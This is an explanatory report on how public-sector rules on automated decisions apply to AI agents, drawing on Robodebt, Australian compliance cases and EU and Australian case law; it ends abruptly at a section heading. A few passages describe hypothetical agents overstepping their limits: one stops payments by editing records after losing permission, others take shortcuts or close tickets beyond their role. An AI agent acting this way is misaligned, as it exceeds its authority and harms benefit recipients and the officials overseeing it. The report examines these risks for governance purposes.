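# How public sector rules on automated decisions apply to AI agents

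## What do rules on automated government decisions cover, and what do AI agents do differently?

An administrative decision is one that a public body makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. Officials make such decisions when they grant or cancel benefits, issue permits or admit people at a border. Public bodies have used computers in this work for decades, a practice usually called automated decision-making (ADM). The term covers any use of a computer system for all or part of the decision process, from a program that adds up points to a model that estimates the risk of fraud.

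Most government rules on automated decision-making (ADM) suit a system that takes in facts about one person and produces one decision about that person. Some governments are now deploying AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. In one run, an agent with the right permissions could read a person's file, write to that person, stop a payment and change a record. It is often hard to tell which of those actions the rules would treat as the decision.

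### Administrative decisions and the duties that come with them

Canada's federal government has one of the clearer definitions of an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines it as a decision that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. The category is wide enough to include launching an investigation into someone's conduct, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists as an example even though the person has not yet lost anything. Research and programme evaluation fall outside the category. German law uses a narrower concept, the administrative act, which section 35 of the Administrative Procedure Act defines as a measure by which an authority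 settles an individual case with direct legal effect outside the administration.

An official making such a decision has several duties, and the most basic is to act within legal authority, doing only what a statute or another legal power allows. Where the statute names the office-holder who decides, nobody else may decide unless the law permits delegation. The power often includes discretion, meaning that the official chooses between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of the case. An official who instead applies a fixed rule to every case has fettered that discretion, and a court can set the result aside.

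The official also owes the person procedural fairness, which means giving them notice and a chance to be heard by an unbiased decision-maker. The law requires more when the stakes are higher. A deportation may require an oral hearing, while a letter and a few weeks to reply may be enough for a small debt.

Decisions must also be rational. Common-law courts ask whether the official considered the factors the statute makes relevant, ignored irrelevant ones, and reached a result the evidence could support. Since its 2019 judgment in *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada has looked for reasoning that is justified, transparent and intelligible. Courts in continental Europe more often test proportionality, which means asking whether a measure goes further than its purpose requires.

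Legal traditions differ on whether governments must give reasons for their decisions. The High Court of Australia held in *Osmond* (1986) that the common law imposes no general duty to do so, so Australians depend on particular statutes. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions to give reasons and to hear a person before taking an individual measure against them. National codes, including Germany's, put similar duties on national authorities.

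Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can usually ask for review. In judicial review, a court checks whether the decision was lawful and, if it wasn't, normally sends the matter back to the agency. In merits review, a reviewer considers the matter afresh and can replace the decision with a better one. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal conducts merits review for social security and many other federal matters.

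Nearly all of these duties depend on the date of the decision. The official must hear the person before deciding and, where reasons are required, give them with the decision or soon after. The deadline for going to court generally runs from the day the person learns of the decision: 28 days under Australia's main judicial review statute, 30 days in Canada's Federal Court, and one month in Germany. These duties and deadlines are harder to apply when a process has no clear date of decision.

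### Three frameworks for automated decisions

Canada's directive is a binding instruction to departments from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, but it is not a statute. AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an archived copy of the 2023 text, gives its start date as 1 April 2019, with a year for departments to comply. It covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, because of that agency's founding statute. Before launching a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The level determines how much notice, explanation and human involvement the department must provide. According to the Government of Canada's scope guide, the directive applies even where an officer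 makes the final decision, if a system supplied a score, a summary or an intermediate finding. Sanctions are internal, and the Treasury Board can take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. A person who loses a benefit cannot normally sue on the directive alone.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has directly bound companies and public bodies in every member state since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" makes the article far narrower than the Canadian directive. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. The article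 allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and cases where EU or national law authorises the decision and sets safeguards. Public bodies rely mostly on that last exception. Someone who believes an agency has broken the article can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, which is more recourse than the Canadian directive offers.

Australia has no dedicated statute on automated decision-making (ADM) yet. Federal agencies that use ADM are subject to general administrative law: the High Court's power under section 75(v) of the Constitution to restrain federal officers, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, and the statute for each programme. Some programme statutes treat a computer's decision as an official's. The general law binds agencies whatever technology they use, but it contains few rules specific to machines. Pressure for a dedicated statute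 has grown since Robodebt, the unlawful automated scheme for raising welfare debts.

### How an AI agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns some of that text into actions.

The agency that sets up the agent gives it a goal in words, a list of tools, and permissions for each tool. A tool might be a database search, an email account or a function that changes a payment's status. The model receives the goal and any information gathered so far (engineers call this step perceiving), works out what to do next (reasoning) and requests a tool (acting). The surrounding software checks the request against the permissions, runs it and adds the result to the record. The model uses the updated record to choose its next action,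 and the cycle repeats until the goal is met, the software stops it or a person steps in.

That running record is the agent's short-term memory. Some agents also have a long-term store, which carries information from one case to the next. Where several agents share the work, for example with one planning and another sending letters, orchestration software assigns tasks, grants permissions, records actions and can hold an action until a person approves it. The agents and this software together make up an agentic AI system. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) distinguishes these systems from earlier tools by the role of people, who set the goal and the boundaries but no longer direct each step.

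Software varies widely in how much it does before a person reviews its work. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. At level 1 (assistive), the software suggests free times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. At level 2 (semi-autonomous), it proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval. At level 3 (high autonomy), it takes an instruction such as "Schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa, and Darren next week", books the meeting using delegated permissions, logs what it did and notifies the user. At level 4 (adaptive autonomy), it also watches for changes in people's calendars, moves the meeting within set limits and passes exceptions to a person.

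At level 2, a person must approve the action before it happens, which engineers call human-in-the-loop. Levels 3 and 4 have at most human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a person watches the system and can stop or override it.

The scale measures how independently an agent acts, but not how serious its mistakes could be. A wrongly booked meeting wastes a minute of a few people's time, while a mistake by an equally independent agent handling a benefit could leave someone unable to pay the rent. The scale also combines who starts the process with how far the agent goes before it checks back with a human, which *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) treats separately. An agent that acts at a citizen's request is in a different legal position from one that opens a case against that citizen unprompted.

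### A worked example: the benefit-review agent

The following agent is invented, and it describes no real agency's system. A benefits agency sets it the goal of finding and correcting overpayments, and gives it permission to do the following:

1. It reads a recipient's file and a data feed from the tax authority.
2. It infers from the two that the recipient has undeclared earnings.
3. It emails the recipient a request for payslips, with a deadline.
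4. It suspends the payment when no reply comes.
5. It records a debt for the amount it calculates was overpaid.
6. It refers the debt for recovery.

Officials set the agent's goal and permissions and can read its log, but they don't approve individual steps. This puts the agent at level 3 or higher on the Canadian scale. If an official had to approve steps 3 to 6 before the agent carried them out, it would be at level 2.

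An older kind of system receives an application, applies a formula and returns "eligible" or "not eligible". It decides at an identifiable moment, and the time is recorded in its log. The benefit-review agent has no single moment of decision. Everything after step 2 depends on the inference made there, but nothing changes for the recipient that day. Step 4 takes away income, and step 5 asserts a legal liability. A lawyer trying to establish when the recipient should have had a hearing, or when the 28 days began to run, could choose any of these steps.

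An agent's path is also not fixed in advance. In conventional software, a programmer has written out the branches, and a lawyer can read them before launch and check them against the statute. An agent chooses its next action based on what it has just read. It might look through older files before writing to one recipient but write to another at once, because of a difference in their records that no one anticipated. Testing can show how the agent usually behaves, but it can't list everything the agent might do. In its guide on agents, the Government of Canada warns of systems that take shortcuts or automate steps that call for judgment, even when the instructions looked clear.

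The effects also begin before any final decision. Suppose the earnings in the tax feed were back pay for work the recipient did before claiming the benefit, and the email went to an address she no longer checks. By step 4 she has lost her income, although nobody has decided that she owes anything. A careful review at step 5 would come too late to help her pay that month's rent.

Finally, the agent acts across several agencies' systems. It draws on the tax authority's data, changes the benefits agency's records and sends a debt to the body that collects it. Each may have its own statute and its own procedure for correcting errors. In Canada, the directive would cover the benefits department but not the tax agency that supplied the data. Connected systems can also produce effects that nobody intended. In one hypothetical case in the Government of Canada's guide, an agent that should only draft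 replies starts closing people's requests, because certain actions in the ticketing software automatically mark a ticket as resolved.

These differences are partly ones of degree. Human caseworkers also proceed in stages, suspend payments while they investigate and rely on other agencies' data. Computers could send letters and raise debts long before language models existed. Some rules also cover more than a single decision. The Canadian scope guide, for example, expressly includes a system that makes "one or more decisions in a series". Only the unfixed path is really new, and it makes the other three differences harder to manage, because an agency can put a safeguard in front of a suspension only if it knows where in the process suspensions happen. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) likewise argues that existing governance frameworks were not designed for systems that gather data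 from several sources, reason in probabilities and then act.

### What governments have deployed so far

The agents that public bodies now use do much less than the one in the example. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that argues for agents in government, acknowledged in May 2025 that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only beginning to experiment with them.

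Ukraine's Diia.AI is the best documented of the systems that have launched since. *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry that the country's national contact point added to the OECD's register of AI policies, describes an assistant in open beta on the state's online services portal. A user who types a request for an income certificate receives it in their account, with an email when it is ready, and the entry doesn't mention an official handling the request. When the OECD last updated the entry, in April 2026, the certificate was the only service that the assistant delivered from start to finish. For everything else it gives guidance, such as pointing someone whose home is damaged to the compensation programme and explaining how to upload photographs. The developers built it on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and keep data from state registries out of the cloud. They also acknowledge that its responses vary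 with the wording of a request, which would matter much more if the assistant issued suspensions instead of certificates that users ask for.

In Britain, an agent called Bobbi answers questions from the public for three police forces. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Coming for Government's Hold Music*, it resolved 82% of queries in its first week without passing them to a human. The article is trade press about companies selling such systems, and a query can count as resolved even if the answer was wrong. Malaysia's MyGOV chat service, still in beta, returned in August 2026 able to retrieve a user's personal government records. *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026), from the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau, reports that the service still made errors on basic questions in the site's own tests.

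Other launches that attracted attention either were not agents or had only been announced. The US government's America.gov portal uses more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility. At its launch in September 2026 it could not file applications, so it was a chatbot rather than an agent (*US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, The News International, 2026). That month, South Korea announced that every citizen would have free access to AI agents by the end of the year, with beta testing from October. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) describes services that make reservations and payments on the user's instructions, run by consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. Those agents would act for citizens, so the rules on official decisions would apply to them only indirectly.

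Broader surveys count AI of every kind, so they can't show how many agents are in use, but they suggest that most governments remain cautious. In Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. Of those with a known status, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet launched. Agencies classed 445 of the total as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome with serious consequences. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 64% of member countries used generative AI somewhere in government, mostly for lower-risk work such as drafting and summarising.

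None of the deployed systems described here can cut off a payment or raise a debt. Canada's guide on agents would keep that limit for now, because it recommends narrow internal tasks, with public servants making the final decisions. But the uses it endorses include agents that check incoming applications against eligibility rules, retrieve files from internal systems and flag what they find for an official. These tasks resemble steps 1 and 2 of the example. Giving such an agent permission to write to the payment system, as well as read from it, is a small technical change that would let it carry out step 4.

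## What went wrong when Australia automated benefit decisions?

Australian agencies let much simpler software raise debts and cancel payments years before anyone proposed AI agents for such work. Two programmes, Robodebt and the Targeted Compliance Framework, produced unlawful results. In a third, which decides how much home care older people receive, the law stops officials from correcting the computer's decisions. All three systems followed fixed rules written by people.

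### Robodebt

The Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments, and the government launched it in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that later examined it, the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on a method called income averaging. A typical case went like this:

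1. The tax office supplied a person's total earnings for a past year.
2. A computer compared the total with the earnings that the person had declared while on benefits.
3. If the two differed, the department asked the person to confirm or correct the figure online.
4. If the person didn't reply, or no longer had payslips, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole year.
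5. It recalculated the person's benefit from those averages and recorded the difference as a debt.
6. The department demanded repayment, in some cases through private debt collectors.

The scheme broke the law at steps 4 and 5. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which an annual total does not show.

A simplified example shows how a false debt arises. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight. A recipient can earn up to $150 a fortnight before the payment falls, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. A student works for 13 fortnights, earns $1,600 in each and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she studies, earns nothing and receives the full $600 each fortnight. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

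She earns $20,800 over the year, an average of $800 a fortnight. The system treats her as having earned $800 in each fortnight she was on benefits. That is $650 over the limit, so the system cuts her entitlement by $325 a fortnight and records a debt of $4,225 for the 13 fortnights.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, an expert engaged by the Royal Commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

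The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. An agency that claims a debt needs evidence of it, but under Robodebt the department treated a mismatch in the data as enough unless the recipient disproved the debt. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010, possibly from an employer that had since closed. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income had not been enough to establish her debt.

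Before 2015, staff had mostly treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and they could ask the employer for pay records. The new scheme took staff out of most cases. The Royal Commission called this removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). The debts were unlawful because they relied on averaged figures with no other evidence, so an official who did the same averaging by hand would have raised the same invalid debts. Automation let the department do this on a scale that staff could not have matched. The trade outlet Mortgage Business reported, in *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

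The scheme lasted that long even though some recipients challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which conducted merits review at the time, had rejected income averaging in many cases. But each ruling settled only one person's debt and did not bind the department in later cases.

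The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) appeared on 7 July 2023 with 57 recommendations. Its central finding, according to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), was that the scheme got people's debts wrong and its method broke the Social Security Act's rules for working out income. The government had already reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

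### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Many Australians on unemployment payments have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks, known as mutual obligations. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia (formerly the Department of Human Services) reduces and cancels payments. Both agencies depend on a large, mostly automated computer system.

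A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit, and further demerits lead through three zones.

| Zone | How a person enters it | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Starts with an employment service | The first demerit moves the person to the Warning Zone |
| Warning | Receives a first demerit | The third demerit leads to an interview with the employment service provider, and the fifth to an assessment by Services Australia |
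| Penalty | Services Australia finds the person capable of meeting the requirements | The first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation, four weeks without payment and a new application |

Failures can also lead to a suspension, which stops the payment temporarily, though the person may later receive it in full. A suspension can also lead to cancellation if the person doesn't meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks.

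The unlawful step came at the third failure in the Penalty Zone. An official at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official thought they had none, the official recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. Until 2022 that matched the law, which said the department's head, or an official acting for them, "must" impose the penalty once there was a persistent failure and no reasonable excuse.

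On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". This gave officials discretion, so after rejecting an excuse they also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The material published with the bill included the example of a person who missed a morning appointment but came in later the same day. But nobody changed the computer system or the officials' procedures. The system kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and officials never considered whether cancellation was appropriate.

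The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found the cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The social security statute treats a computer program's decisions as those of the department's head, but this did not make the cancellations lawful, because neither the program nor any official had exercised the discretion.

The agencies had a chance to prevent this. In April 2021, while they were preparing the bill, Services Australia asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and said a discussion was "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. Within DEWR, the policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the amendment.

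Quality assurance did not find the error either. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the instructions staff had written for it. The Ombudsman saw no assurance that these tests compared the software with the statute. Services Australia had a process for spotting decisions that the law didn't support, but that process started from the assumption that the automated cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else.

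DEWR then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations. It received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused them on 4 July. Another 45 people had payments cancelled automatically after that under the separate provision on reconnection, which DEWR did not pause until 24 September. It first briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November.

As a safeguard, the 2022 act also required DEWR's head to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. The framework still did not exist when the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, more than three years later. DEWR said it had held the framework back to keep it consistent with wider government work on automated decisions after Robodebt. The Ombudsman answered that DEWR could have made one and revised it later.

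The system also had ordinary software faults. Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. The repairs caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, including one not to resume the cancellations until it was satisfied that they would be lawful.

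### The aged care assessment tool

The Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for care that helps older Australians stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support (HelloCare, 2025), and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. Like Robodebt, it is not an AI agent.

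The tool uses 11 established measures of a person's condition. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that their errors compound when the measures are combined. For example, if each measure were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only 57% of assessments. Some, but not all, of these errors would change the funding level, and an experienced assessor might notice that the result looked wrong.

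However, the assessor can't replace it. Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, an official called an assessment delegate decides the funding level. According to an internal note in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the delegate must follow the "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". The rules prescribe the algorithm's method, so a delegate who chose a different level because of their own clinical judgment would be breaking the law.

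This is almost the reverse of what happened in the Targeted Compliance Framework, where the statute required judgment but the process left it out. In aged care, the statute names a human decision-maker but leaves that person little to decide, and an official can unlawfully fetter a discretion only if the law has granted one.

According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that officials had removed the power to override the tool ahead of the 2024–25 budget. The change didn't reach everyone at once. Guidance from May 2025 still told assessors they could accept or adjust the results.

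The same rules limited what a person could gain from a review. Reviewers also had to use the prescribed method, so a reviewer who thought the funding too low could not set a higher level, as they could in an ordinary merits review. They could only order another assessment and see whether the new answers changed the result. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review rose nearly sixfold.

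The department defends the rule by arguing that money for aged care is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. Consistency is a real advantage because two assessors can reach different views of the same person, but it doesn't help someone whose circumstances the method handles badly.

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. In June the health minister, Mark Butler, began a three-month review of the tool but left out human oversight, according to Egan (2026) in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*. The department did start letting assessors correct mistakes in completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thought this avoided the deeper questions about the tool. Letting assessors correct wrong answers does not help when the algorithm has given correct answers the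 wrong weight.

By early July the Senate had passed a bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston to restore human oversight. The governing Labor Party opposed it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would create its own mechanism instead. The government later announced plans for legislation to let humans intervene when a result is "clearly incorrect". The industry body Ageing Australia welcomed the change.

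The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October. It found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers turned into results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

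The sixfold rise in review requests is evidence of widespread dissatisfaction. But the investigation didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, and nobody has published an error rate.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027. In late November 2026 a Senate committee was still calling for an immediate change in the law, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

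### What carries over to AI agents

The invented benefit-review agent goes through nearly the same steps as Robodebt, from a mismatch with tax data to a debt referred for recovery. It also suspends the payment first, which Robodebt did not need to do because many of its targets had already left the benefits system. A missing reply is no better evidence of undeclared earnings when a language model draws the inference. If the agency has no other evidence, the debt at step 5 has the same legal weakness as Robodebt's debts.

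The Targeted Compliance Framework shows why it matters where in a process a human is involved. An official was involved in each of the 964 cancellations, but answered an earlier question, about the person's excuse. An agency could easily repeat this with an AI agent by asking an official to confirm that a recipient had undeclared earnings, then letting the agent suspend the payment automatically. The official would have approved a finding of fact without considering whether the suspension was appropriate.

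The 45 later cancellations happened after DEWR paused one legal route to cancellation while another stayed open. Similarly, an AI agent with several tools may have more than one way to stop a payment, and some may be hard to foresee. For example, an agent that had lost permission to suspend payments could still stop one if it were able to change a person's recorded address or income in a way that made the payment system stop paying automatically.

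AI agents don't make errors as consistently as these systems did. Once lawyers understood the fault in the compliance system, DEWR could search its records for everyone whose payment had been cancelled in that way. Similarly, anyone who knew that Robodebt averaged income could work out which debts were doubtful. A language model may handle two nearly identical files differently, so finding one bad decision doesn't reveal which others are bad.

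This also makes testing harder. If a fixed rule always mishandles students with summer jobs, one test case involving such a student will expose it. But if an agent makes a serious mistake in one case out of 200, with no obvious pattern, an auditor who checks 100 random cases has about a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes. Across 100,000 cases, the agent would wrong about 500 people.

Variation could sometimes help. An agent might notice from a file that someone was a student and ask the employer for payslips before continuing, which is roughly what staff did before Robodebt. But it might not do the same for the next student. An agency can reduce that risk by having the agent pass the figures to a conventional program that calculates the debt. The arithmetic would then be the same for everyone, and the agency would have to check the program against the statute, as it should have done with averaging.

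## Which of an agent's steps count as a decision in law?

Most of an official's duties apply only if there is a decision, so it matters which of the benefit-review agent's six steps count as one. Courts and regulators would disagree, because they developed their tests for different purposes. Some tests limit what people can challenge in court, one determines whether an office has already used a power, and others determine which computer systems need safeguards.

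### Final decisions and preliminary steps in Australia

Australia's main judicial review statute lets people challenge a "decision" made under an enactment, but it doesn't define the word. The leading interpretation comes from the High Court's *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v. Bond and Others* (1990). Alan Bond controlled several companies with television and radio licences. After an inquiry into his conduct, the broadcasting tribunal concluded that he would not be found fit to hold a licence, and therefore that his companies were no longer fit to hold theirs.

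Chief Justice Mason, writing for the majority, held that a reviewable decision is one that a statute provides for. It will usually be "final or operative and determinative", and it must settle a matter of substance. An intermediate conclusion does not qualify unless the statute provides for it.

The broadcasting statute provided for a finding that the companies were unfit, because unfitness was a ground for suspending or revoking a licence. The companies could therefore challenge that finding before the tribunal had decided what to do about their licences. The statute did not provide for a finding about Bond himself, who held no licence, so that finding was not reviewable on its own, even though the tribunal's case against the companies depended on it.

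Mason was concerned about efficiency. If people could challenge every intermediate finding in court, they could break one administrative process into many lawsuits. The statute also allows challenges to "conduct" that leads up to a decision, but Mason limited this to procedure, such as taking evidence or refusing an adjournment. Two of the five judges would have read both "decision" and "conduct" more broadly.

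At step 2, the agent infers that the recipient has undeclared earnings. This inference resembles the finding about Bond, so the recipient probably could not challenge it separately. That would change if the benefits statute required a formal finding of undeclared income before a suspension. The same action by the same software could therefore be a decision in one benefit programme and a preliminary step in another.

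### Whether a decision needs a human mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a computer-generated letter. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which it had discretion to do. The officer handling the request, Ian Celantano, discussed payment with Pintarich by phone, and Pintarich asked for the terms in writing to show his bank.

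Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It called this a "payout figure" that included interest, although the sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax itself.

Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. In February Celantano told the accountant that the office was still considering the interest. In May the office refused to cancel most of the interest and asked for another $344,604.90. A year later, after further requests, it cancelled part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the 2014 letter had already cancelled nearly all the interest, so the office had no power to decide again.

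Pintarich lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with his reading of the letter, but held that a decision to cancel interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. They took the test from an earlier refugee case, in which nobody doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion and the dispute was about when it became final. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that people might see the result as unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

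Justice Kerr, dissenting, asked whether sending the letter was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to decide, was handling the request and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared Celantano's situation to that of an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. Nobody could rely on such letters if agencies could disown them by pointing to what an officer had privately thought. Kerr also doubted that the problem would stay rare, and wrote that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

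The dissent looks stronger now than it did in 2018. An agent can send thousands of letters that no official has read, so a mismatch between a letter and an official's intentions is no longer a rare accident. The majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue. It distinguished a case in which two organisers wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The local council had refused one permit by granting the other, whether or not anyone had thought about the refusal.

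Some statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's, as Australia's social security law does. Without such a clause, the effect of *Pintarich* depends on what the agent does. If the agent wrongly tells a recipient by email that her debt has been cancelled, the email probably wouldn't bind the agency. If the agent suspends her payment, she could argue that the agency had no legal basis for stopping the money because nobody had decided to. But that argument might also prevent her from challenging the suspension under a statute that gives her a right to challenge "decisions".

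### Scores that others rely on in the European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR also applies only if there is a decision. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency whose scores it concerned. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed it to banks, which accepted or refused the person's application. The court had to determine whether the score itself could be a decision, or only the bank's refusal.

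The ECJ held that the SCHUFA score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, the court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's main reason, which was that if the score were only a preparatory act, organisations could get around Article 22 and people would face "a lacuna in legal protection". The court also noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

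This is close to the opposite of the approach in *Bond*. In Australia, a finding is only a step towards the decision even if everything else rests on it, whereas in the EU an early output can be the decision because so much rests on it. The Australian court could read "decision" narrowly because the companies could still attack the finding about Bond when they challenged the finding about themselves. The European court was dealing with two organisations, one that did the calculation and another that refused the loan.

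The benefit-review agent both makes the inference and suspends the payment, so there is less need to treat the inference as a decision. The SCHUFA reasoning would matter more if an official had to approve each suspension but followed the agent's inference almost every time.

Austria's courts have considered a similar arrangement within a single public body. The public employment service developed a statistical model, AMAS, that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers would have had to use it from 1 January 2021, according to *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. They were also supposed to discuss each person's wishes, work history and reasons for being unemployed.

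The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in December 2023 and ordered a fresh review. This was two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found no breach of the GDPR and confirmed that advisers had kept full authority to decide.

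The employment service won too late to save the system. It had already had to delete all the data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as "definitively dead". An adviser can have full authority to disagree with a score and still almost never do so. The ban took effect before advisers had to use the model, so nobody knows how often they would have departed from its estimates.

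Austrian courts have not retreated from the SCHUFA reasoning in general. In a later case about credit reports, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that an automated result has a sufficient effect on a person if it plays a decisive role in someone else's decision about them. An agency whose officials approve an agent's work would therefore need to show that the officials really make the decisions. Whether they do depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

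Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, explains in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that using an agent does not always involve an automated decision under Article 22. Its example is an agent that collects news and sends employees summaries that match their stated interests. The guide also describes a separate class of "other automated actions". For example, an agent that emails information or transfers a file can breach someone's confidentiality without deciding anything about them. The AEPD wants organisations to manage the risks of such actions and to plan from the start how to reverse some of them.

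### The British regulator's draft definition

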